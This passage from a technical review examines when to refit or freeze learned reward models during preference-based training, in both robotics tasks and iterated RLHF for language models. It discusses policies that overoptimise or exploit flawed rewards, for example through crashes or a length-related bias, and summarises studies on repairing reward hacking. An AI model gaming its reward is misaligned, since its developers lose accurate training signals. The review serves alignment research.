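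With the late freeze, the highest-reward region in the maze was much smaller and stayed inside the food area, so the agent reliably went in. The lander's reward changed more fundamentally, now favouring a slow vertical speed and penalising descent faster than 0.55 in the simulator's units. The agent slowed down as it lost height and landed softly. On both tasks, the agent earned nearly as much true reward as one trained directly on the true reward.

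The early labels probably missed these errors because the errors did not matter yet. While the agent is still learning to come down near the pad, being close to the ground separates most good flights from most bad ones. Speed becomes the important difference only once nearly every flight reaches the ground, and by then the early-freeze run had no labels left.

The experiment covers only two tasks, with one run per condition, and the only participant was one of the paper's authors. That person had seen the first runs fail and may have paid more attention to landing speed in the second. The LunarLander comparison is also weak because the original decline was gradual, and the late-freeze agent trained for only 10 episodes after the freeze, which is hardly enough for a similar decline to show. The maze result is more convincing because that agent trained for another 100 episodes, though that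 is still only a third as many as the early-freeze agent had. The detailed change in the learned rewards is better evidence than the curves, since it explains the crashes and the soft landings.

The result was different when a script labelled the trajectories instead of a person. Agents trained with a reward frozen after 100 episodes on the same two tasks were, on average over five runs, about as good as those trained on rewards fitted in advance to the script's labels. This may be because the script judged each trajectory by its exact true reward, including the penalty for a crash, while the person had to judge from videos. The human runs may also have been unlucky. Either way, a freezing point that works with scripted labels may be too early when a person provides them.

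### What late labels can and cannot add

Collecting labels as late as possible can have a drawback. Late labels mostly cover competent behaviour, which may be why some of the rewards that McKinney and colleagues tested were poor at training new agents. This matters if the program later resets the policy.

Late labels are also less useful if both clips come from the same policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* normally compares the current policy with a separate reference policy. Replacing half of each batch with comparisons of the current policy against itself made learning less stable and increased the number of labels needed. On the glucose-control task, performance fell in later rounds. On the pandemic task, the mixed batches started worse but eventually did better, so these comparisons can still be useful, perhaps for refining a policy that is already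 roughly right.

Continuing to update can also hurt performance in language-model training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that the performance of earlier methods for training on fresh preferences dropped sharply after some number of batches. Those methods update the policy as well as the reward model, so the reward updates may not be the cause.

Several studies have varied the total number of labels, and most found that the benefit levels off. In Bewley and colleagues' aircraft-handling tasks, going beyond 1,000 labels or 200 trajectories brought little improvement, and reducing them to 250 labels or 50 trajectories caused no major drop in performance. *OPRIDE* (2026), which chooses its queries from a fixed set of recordings, likewise found only marginal gains from further queries beyond a certain number. In Christiano and colleagues' robotics experiments, training with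 700 labels nearly matched training on the true reward, and 1,400 labels did slightly better than the true reward.

But a levelling-off can happen either because the reward is good enough or because the agent has stopped producing anything worth labelling. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues compared budgets of 6,800 labels and a half, a quarter and a sixth of that number. On the Atari game Hero, agents that learned from preferences alone did not benefit from more labels. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they made no progress with any budget. All three games are hard to explore, and agents did much better on Hero and Montezuma's Revenge when they also had human demonstrations. Getting off a plateau like this requires different behaviour to label. Collecting more labels on the same behaviour will not help, and neither will freezing the reward earlier.

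These studies are less helpful for choosing when to freeze the reward, because they vary the number of labels rather than the point at which updates stop. Bewley and colleagues also varied the number of episodes with the number of labels fixed, but their agent stopped training when the labelling ended. Only Bewley and Lecue's small experiment fixes the number of labels, varies the freezing point and lets the agent keep training afterwards.

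### Four ways to spend 600 labels

Suppose an agent will train for 400 episodes and a person can give 600 labels. The program could freeze the reward model at a preset point, freeze it when its accuracy on new labels stops changing, gradually reduce the labelling rate, or save some labels until the policy seems to have converged. The table shows one version of each plan.

| Rule | Episodes 1–100 | 101–200 | 201–300 | 301–400 |
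|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at episode 300 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Freeze when accuracy is stable | 150 | 150, unless frozen | 150, unless frozen | 150, unless frozen |
| Taper | 385 | 101 | 65 | 49 |
| Keep a reserve | 160 | 160 | 160 | Up to 120 |

#### A fixed budget and freezing point

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of batches. The program collects a batch of 20 labels every 10 episodes, refits the reward each time and freezes it after the thirtieth batch. The policy then has 100 episodes to settle. The designer knows in advance how many labels are needed and can book the labeller's time.

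Bewley and Lecue's human experiment supports freezing the reward late in training, subject to the limits described above. It does not support episode 300 in particular, or three-quarters of the way through training in general. Training should probably not continue too long after the freeze, because the policy may eventually find flaws in a fixed reward, as the earlier glucose-control results suggest.

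The rule does not depend on how the run is going. If the agent first learns to land at episode 290, the person will have one batch of labels left to teach it to land softly.

#### Stable accuracy on fresh labels

This rule uses the accuracy check described earlier and freezes the reward model when its accuracy on new batches has stopped changing. But 600 labels are too few for a very precise test. If the model is right about 80% of the time and the program compares one block of 100 labels with the next, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points, so the check could easily miss a real fall from 80% to 72%.

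Even with a precise test, this rule can stop updates too early. The stuck robot's reward model ranks one shuffle against another as well in the tenth batch as in the fifth, so the rule would freeze the reward while running still has a reward of −1. Better prediction of labels doesn't guarantee a better agent, either. On two of their aircraft tasks, Bewley and colleagues found that reward trees predicted the collected labels more accurately than neural networks but produced worse agents. On a scale where 0% is the return of an agent trained on the true reward and 100% is that of a random policy, so lower is better, the agents trained on trees scored 12% and 5%, compared with 0% and 1.4% for those trained on networks.

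No experiment appears to have used fresh-label accuracy to decide when to freeze the reward. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) has a similar-looking rule, but uses it to end a single refit. The refit stops when the training loss has changed by less than 10% three times in a row. The agent then resumes training, and the reward model stays fixed until its next update.

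A program could instead stop updating the reward once refits no longer change the policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* gives this rule some theoretical support by proving that if the best policy under the learned reward is the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The labeller has already compared this policy's trajectories with the reference policy's, and the refitted reward agrees with all of those labels. Since the policy is optimal under the refitted reward, its trajectories rank at least as high as the reference trajectories under that reward, and therefore under the true reward too.

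The proof assumes that the labels contain no mistakes and that the labeller has compared every possible pair of trajectories from the two policies. 600 labels would rarely cover every pair. The guarantee is also weak when the reference policy is poor. For example, if the reference policy leaves the robot lying still, a policy that has settled on shuffling passes the test.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes another approach, in which the learner incurs a fixed penalty for each comparison and requests one only when its two highest expected rewards are close. Labelling then stops once there is a clear favourite. The paper gives only preliminary results for this rule, and premature convergence is a case where it would fail. The stuck robot's two highest rewards are 1 for shuffling and 0 for lying still. Whether or not the learner counts these as close, it will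 never request a comparison involving running, which ranks last.

#### A tapering rate

A taper removes the need to choose when to freeze the reward, because updates become less frequent until training ends. The figures in the table follow Christiano and colleagues' approach, with a quarter of the labels collected on an untrained policy and the rest at a falling rate. The rate follows their Atari curve, scaled to 400 episodes. Nearly two-thirds of the labels arrive in the first 100 episodes, and about 18 labels arrive in the last 40 episodes.

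Kharyal and colleagues give two reasons for a taper. Early labels limit the effect of the reward model's random starting values, and longer gaps later give the agent more time to adapt to each new reward. They tested a taper in 2026 with a method that learns from ratings of single clips instead of comparisons. Removing both the taper and a special way of choosing clips made little difference on two of three tasks. Either one alone maintained performance, and using both brought small but consistent gains. When they added the same taper to several existing methods, including PEBBLE, SURF and QPA, performance stayed about the same or got worse.

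In the B-Pref experiments, which used scripted labellers, a falling schedule was also less effective than a constant one. There is therefore more experimental evidence on tapering than on the other rules, but much of it is unfavourable. For the two tasks in Bewley and Lecue's human experiment, a taper would put most of the labels early in training, when they proved least useful. It would still leave a few for late corrections, unlike an early freeze.

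#### A reserve for after apparent convergence

Under the last plan, the program uses 480 labels over the first 300 episodes, then provisionally freezes the reward and saves a copy of the policy. After about 50 more episodes of training, the labeller compares the policy's behaviour with the saved copy's. If the newer policy is worse, the program starts updating the reward again with the rest of the reserved labels.

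Forty comparisons are enough for a usable test, in which the newer policy is judged worse if the labeller chooses the older one 26 or more times. If the two policies were equally good, this would happen only about 4% of the time. If the labeller preferred the older one in 70% of comparisons, the test would detect the decline about 80% of the time. Whole landings would make better clips than short segments, because a fast approach may look fine until the craft hits the ground.

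This test can detect a fall like the one in LunarLander, but not a policy that was poor all along, since the stuck robot's old and new policies both shuffle. The remaining 80 labels should therefore include comparisons with different behaviour, as in the first step of the earlier diagnosis. For the stuck robot, five comparisons of stored running with shuffling would probably be enough to reverse the ranking.

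The 120 labels held in reserve arrive too late to help with early learning, which is a drawback even if the agent never needs them to recover. Bewley and colleagues found that using a quarter of the usual labels caused no major drop in performance, which suggests that this drawback may be small, at least on tasks like theirs. The benefit is harder to estimate because there appears to be no experiment that tests a reserve directly. In the early-freeze runs, the agents scored well on the learned reward before the true reward fell, which is the situation a reserve is meant for. But the late-freeze runs spread their labels throughout training instead of holding any back.

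## Repeated reward learning in language-model training

Developers who train language models on preferences use the same loop as in robotics, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model is the policy, each query shows the labeller two responses to one prompt, and the reward model scores whole responses. In each round of iterated RLHF, developers collect comparisons of the current model's responses, refit the reward model and train the policy on it.

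The starting policy is much better than in robotics, because a language model can already write and developers have usually trained it on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The first comparisons are therefore between readable responses, and going back to the SFT model loses much less than resetting a robot's networks to random values.

Training also penalises the policy for moving away from the SFT model. The reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is typically

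$$\hat r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average log ratio is the KL divergence, measured in nats. The penalty keeps the policy near responses that the early labels cover, but it also holds back good responses that the SFT model rarely gives. Suppose one response scores 2 points more than all the others, and the SFT model gives it once in 10,000 attempts. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy under the penalty multiplies its odds by $e^{2/0.5} \approx 55$, so it appears only about once in 180 attempts.

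Language-model training also tends to have few rounds, often three or four, whereas McKinney and colleagues used 50 in HalfCheetah. The policy trains for a long time between label batches, so it can go badly wrong before the next refit.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how to carry labels, reward models and policies from one round to the next. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and most of their reward models had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the comparisons, and its scores served as the true reward. In each of the four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model from the same starting parameters, and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. Nearly all the results are averages over eight runs.

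| Choice in each round | Options | Most reliable option |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the reward model | Latest round, equal samples from all rounds, or everything | Everything |
| Reward for the policy | Latest model, mean or minimum of all models' scores, or one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with small models |
| Starting policy | SFT model, previous round's policy, or a mixture | SFT model |

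In the first round, the true reward collapsed below zero once the policy moved more than about 200 nats from the SFT model. The KL penalty could hardly prevent this, because with $\beta$ at 0.0001, a divergence of 200 nats lowered the reward by only 0.02 points. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the SFT model kept a positive true reward even at these distances, whichever labels the reward model had used. The gap between predicted and true reward shrank from round to round. Gains levelled off after about three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

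Keeping all the labels worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. In the fourth round, this meant training the reward model on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. Training on 250 comparisons from each of the four rounds did only slightly better than training on the latest 1,000, so most of the benefit seems to come from having more labels, and less of it from mixing old and new ones. Keeping all the labels requires no extra labelling, but the reward models train on 10,000 comparisons over the four rounds instead of 4,000.

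When the models were small, combining reward models worked less well than combining labels. With 160 million parameters, however, the results from using the reward models' mean or minimum score were close by the fourth round to those from keeping all the labels.

### Restarting from the base policy

Wolf and colleagues found that recovery depended on which policy each round started from. They compared policies restarted from the SFT model with policies that continued from the previous round. The continued policies overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Their average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, while policies restarted from the SFT model, with labels sampled in the same way, improved every round. They attribute this to a loss of entropy, meaning that after so much training the policy's responses varied too little for further optimisation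 to work. This failure resembles premature convergence, although it began with overoptimisation.

They also tried starting each round from a mixture of parameters,

$$\theta^{\text{start}}_k = (1-\eta)\,\theta^{\text{start}}_{k-1} + \eta\,\theta^{\text{trained}}_{k-1}$$

With $\eta = 0$ the policy always restarts from the SFT model, and with $\eta = 1$ it continues from the last policy. Intermediate values of $\eta$ gave steady improvement on average, more so with the larger reward model, but the most overoptimised runs did not recover.

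Restarting also limits how far optimisation can go. If good behaviour takes 10,000 steps to learn, a policy restarted every 6,000 steps may never learn it. Each restart also requires the same of the reward model as the retraining test does, which may be another reason to keep old labels.

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers had already restarted from the SFT model in each round, but later work shows that continuing to train the same model can work. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a model with 9 billion parameters continued training after every batch of 64 simulated labels. To prevent the collapse seen in earlier methods, the researchers added a small constant to every training signal. If the reward model gives one response a 70% chance of beating another, the usual signals are +0.2 for the first and −0.2 for the second. A constant of 0.05, for example, would change these to +0.25 and −0.15,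 so training would reinforce good responses more than it suppressed bad ones.

The most efficient version also used disagreement sampling, with 16 responses to each prompt and an ensemble of 100 small networks. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a method that used 200,000 labels, all on responses from the starting model. The researchers extrapolate that the saving would reach 1,000-fold at a million labels.

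Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, also continued from the current policy. A stronger language model acted as the expert, giving scores and detailed written feedback. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, training its reward model on 20,000 pieces of feedback at the start and 10,000 new pieces every 800 steps. This matched the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores. Starting with 3,000 pieces and adding 1,500 every 500 steps achieved about 80% of that improvement.

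A reward model trained only on the scores, with as much data as the 20,000-piece version, did much worse. The policy overoptimised it within 200 steps of every update. The reasons behind a judgement therefore helped more than frequent updates alone, although the researchers ran each method only once or twice. Like Wolf and colleagues, they found overoptimisation hard to reverse, so if the same policy continues between rounds, the reward model needs refitting before the policy overoptimises it.

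### Comparisons that say too little

A refit helps only if the new comparisons are informative. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that the number of labels required by earlier guarantees for online preference training grows exponentially with the reward range, the gap in reward between the best and worst possible responses. This happens because the Bradley–Terry formula flattens out when one response is far better than the other.

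Suppose the starting model's response has a true reward of 0 and two newer responses have rewards of 6 and 7. The newer responses beat the old one 99.75% and 99.91% of the time. The labeller would have to compare each newer response with the old one about 5,500 times for the difference between these win rates to reach two standard errors. Comparing the two newer responses directly takes only about 15 labels, because the better one wins 73% of the time. If both newer responses improve by another point, the number of comparisons needed with the old response grows about 2.7-fold, while the number needed between the newer two stays the same.

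This problem is separate from the one in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, where the policy rarely produces the better response at all. The method that Chen and colleagues propose, SE-POPO, addresses both with two changes:

- It replaces the comparison policy at intervals. Each query pairs a response from the current policy with one from a fixed earlier policy. At the end of the interval, the newly trained policy becomes the next opponent, so the contests stay close enough to be informative.
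- It bases its exploration bonus on the probability of beating that opponent. Earlier methods gave a bonus for high possible reward, which can keep growing after the response is almost certain to win.

Computing the full bonus was too slow, so the researchers used a simpler version that makes the opponent's responses less likely. This pushes the policy to try different responses, but also encourages longer ones.

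They prove that the number of labels grows with at most the seventh power of the reward range $R$, up to logarithmic factors. Their assumptions include preference probabilities that are linear in known features. This is a big improvement on exponential growth for very large ranges, but $R^7$ exceeds $e^R$ for every $R$ from 2 to 21. At $R = 21$, the worst response would beat the best about once in 1.3 billion comparisons. These bounds also leave out constants, so the experiments are a better guide to ordinary training.

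The experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters over three rounds, using a reward model as the labeller. The table shows win rates after the last round for SE-POPO, iterative DPO (which relies on the policy's own randomness) and XPO (from *Exploratory Preference Optimization*).

| Method | Held-out prompts, same judge | AlpacaEval prompts, same judge | AlpacaEval 2, different judge |
|---|---|---|---|
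| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 91.3% | 36.1% |
| XPO | 73.0% | 91.8% | 38.2% |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 92.4% | 40.1% |

SE-POPO led throughout, but it beat iterative DPO by at most about a percentage point when the judge was the same as in training. The lead was larger with a different judge, whose win rates were adjusted for length.

Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent alone, using iterative DPO. After two rounds, the win rate was 87.0% when both responses came from the current policy and 86.8% when one came from the starting model. After three rounds, the gap had widened to 91.2% against 89.4%, as expected if the starting model had become too easy to beat. In control tasks, by contrast, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* found that a separate reference policy helped. A reference policy is probably most useful while it still does some things better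 than the current policy.

### Updating the reward model during training

Refitting the reward model more often can still strengthen an error. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a loop in which the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses reinforces the mistake. In the paper's small simulations, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. A larger reward model substantially improved ordinary training.

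Their remedy changes the policy's reward according to how it expects the next refit to change the reward model. In its simplest practical form, the correction is proportional to

$$\hat r_{\text{new}}(x,y) - \hat r_{\text{old}}(x,y)$$

If the last refit lowered a response's score from 3 to 2, the response is probably still overrated, so the program subtracts a little more. If the score rose, the program adds a little. This could speed up the recovery of an underrated behaviour such as running, but only after a label has begun to raise its score.

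The researchers tested a version of the method that learns from comparisons on a model with 1 billion parameters. They compared it with ordinary iterated training on 817 prompts. There were 374 ties, and the method won 54.6% of the remaining contests. A version that could consult the simulated labeller when choosing responses won 63.2%, so much of the possible gain depends on information that a real training program would not have.

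*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, SAVE, which updates the reward model at every training step without new labels. The reward model scores a group of fresh responses and estimates the average score for the prompt. Training then raises scores clearly above that average and lowers those clearly below it. The reward model's accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and a policy trained with the improved reward model won 33.9% of contests on Arena-Hard instead of 30.2%. However, if the reward model underrates a good response, SAVE may push its score even lower. SAVE may therefore improve a reward model that is already mostly right, but it can't replace a missing comparison.

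Checks against real outcomes do add information. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a reward model to predict the results of machine-learning experiments. Without updates, its predictions exceeded the real rewards by about 2.0 after 96 training steps. With periodic recalibration on real runs, the excess was 0.85 at step 96 and fell to 0.17 by step 128, after a fourth recalibration.

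The timing of updates can also depend on the state of training. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) updates the grading criteria when the policy's responses keep receiving nearly identical scores, and returns to policy training when the criteria stop improving. Such scores could mean that the reward no longer distinguishes between responses, but they may also mean that the policy has stopped producing varied responses.

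Some rewards may not need updating. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a frozen critic as the reward for mathematics. In stable runs, the critic's ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones showed no significant trend over 310 steps. Runs that used its continuous score did well at first but later declined as the policy exploited a length-related bias. Updating the reward can also fail. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) trained the policy and reward together, but the gains on one programming benchmark were temporary and did not carry over to another.

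### What laboratories report

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the longest series of updates, covering 15 versions of Meta's model for social chat. Meta trained reward models on refreshed data in each development cycle. The preference models had 70 billion parameters and learned from annotators' comparisons. Some of the responses came from a pool of different policies, and others were rewritten using expert-designed prompts, so annotators could judge responses that the current model might not have produced.

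Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased user engagement in week-long controlled tests, by up to 19.4% on one measure. The tests compared complete models, so they don't show how much the new reward models contributed. Engagement is also a different goal from giving better answers.

Other laboratories describe simpler procedures. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes collecting a large set of preferences, training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning, with rule-based checks for mathematics. Apple's graders disagreed on about 20–30% of sampled comparisons, which limits how accurate any refit could be. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained its policy on an existing open reward model, without collecting new human labels for this stage.
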